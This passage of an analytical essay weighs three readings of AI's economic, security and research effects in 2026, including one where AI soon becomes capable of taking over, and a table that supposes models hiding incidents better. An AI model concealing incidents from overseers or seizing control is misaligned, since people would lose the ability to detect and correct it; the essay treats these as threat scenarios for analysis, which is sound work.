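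Slow changes may get even less response than accidents. At Harvard in November, Raimondo said she had "almost no confidence" that the federal government would deal with AI's effect on jobs, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). She is working on the problem with Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana from the other main party. Gene Sperling, who advised three presidents on the economy, wants the government to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services rather than pay cash to people who lose their work. Both efforts are still at the proposal stage.

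Nothing on the scale of a disaster has happened in 2026, so we can't tell from the year's events whether the executive in Russell's account was right. Those events do show that institutions can fix a particular fault within weeks without changing the pace of AI development. For a warning shot to create a roadblock, people would have to do much more than fix the fault it exposed.

### Three ways to read 2026

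By the end of 2026, AI had probably not yet crossed the disruption threshold in the United States. Economists could see the missing jobs only by comparing employment with a trend line, and productivity was growing at about its normal pace. Security teams had far more flaws to repair, but most people had not had to change how they lived because of AI.

One reading is that this is ordinary technological change and will remain so. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range: six to 16 million) may have to change occupation over the next decade. They think the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces, although the shift between occupations might still be the largest in the country's history. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar.

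On a second interpretation, 2026 is the last calm year before a long period of turmoil. HR Dive describes a scenario by the research arm of the jobs site Indeed in which AI replaces many tasks outright. In that scenario, unemployment reaches as much as 21.2% in the information sector, 11.8% in finance and 10.7% in business services by 2032. The scenario does not include a takeover, so for several years AI is capable enough to put office workers out of work but is still under human control.

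A third reading is that the world is in an intermediate period, but a brief one. AI is only beginning to affect ordinary life, but it is already speeding up its own development, and it may become capable of taking over before most firms have finished reorganising around it. On this reading, the economy of 2026 shows little disruption because adoption is slow, which is weak evidence about how much time is left before AI could take over.

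The predictions for 2027 in this table are inferences from each reading, not published forecasts.

| Reading | Jobs and output | Security | Inside AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | Productivity keeps growing by 2% to 3% a year, and office hiring recovers if interest rates were the main problem | AI finds more flaws, but defenders keep most of the damage small | Models improve, while people still direct the research |
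| Start of a long intermediate period | Firms move from hiring less to laying people off, and office unemployment clearly rises | Attacks begin to interrupt services that the public uses | Progress is fast but stops accelerating |
| Brief passage | Little changes from 2026, or changes come late in the year | Incidents become more serious, or become rare because models hide them better | AI takes over most of the research, and progress keeps accelerating |

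Job statistics would help identify a long intermediate period, but they could not easily distinguish a brief one from ordinary change, because the labour market could be calm in 2027 in either case. A low unemployment rate next autumn should reassure someone who thinks AI is dangerous only once it is widely deployed, but it should do much less to reassure someone who fears a system that is still inside a laboratory. To distinguish a brief intermediate period from ordinary change, people would need another assessment like METR's, preferably at several companies and with fewer redactions.

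On the evidence so far, the first reading fits the economy well but fits poorly with events inside AI companies. A doubled pace of progress could be a one-off gain, which would require little revision to Narayanan and Kapoor's account. If the pace doubles again in 2027, slow adoption in hospitals and law firms will look less like a safeguard and more like a reason the public did not notice the speedup.

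Only the second reading would refute the claim that a long intermediate period needs a roadblock, and it does not require AI progress to be slow by ordinary standards. Greenblatt, who takes the possibility of a sudden takeover seriously, expects AI to be doing all AI research by about 2030 or 2031. If disruption became plain in 2027 and he were right about the date, the intermediate period could last three or four years without a roadblock.
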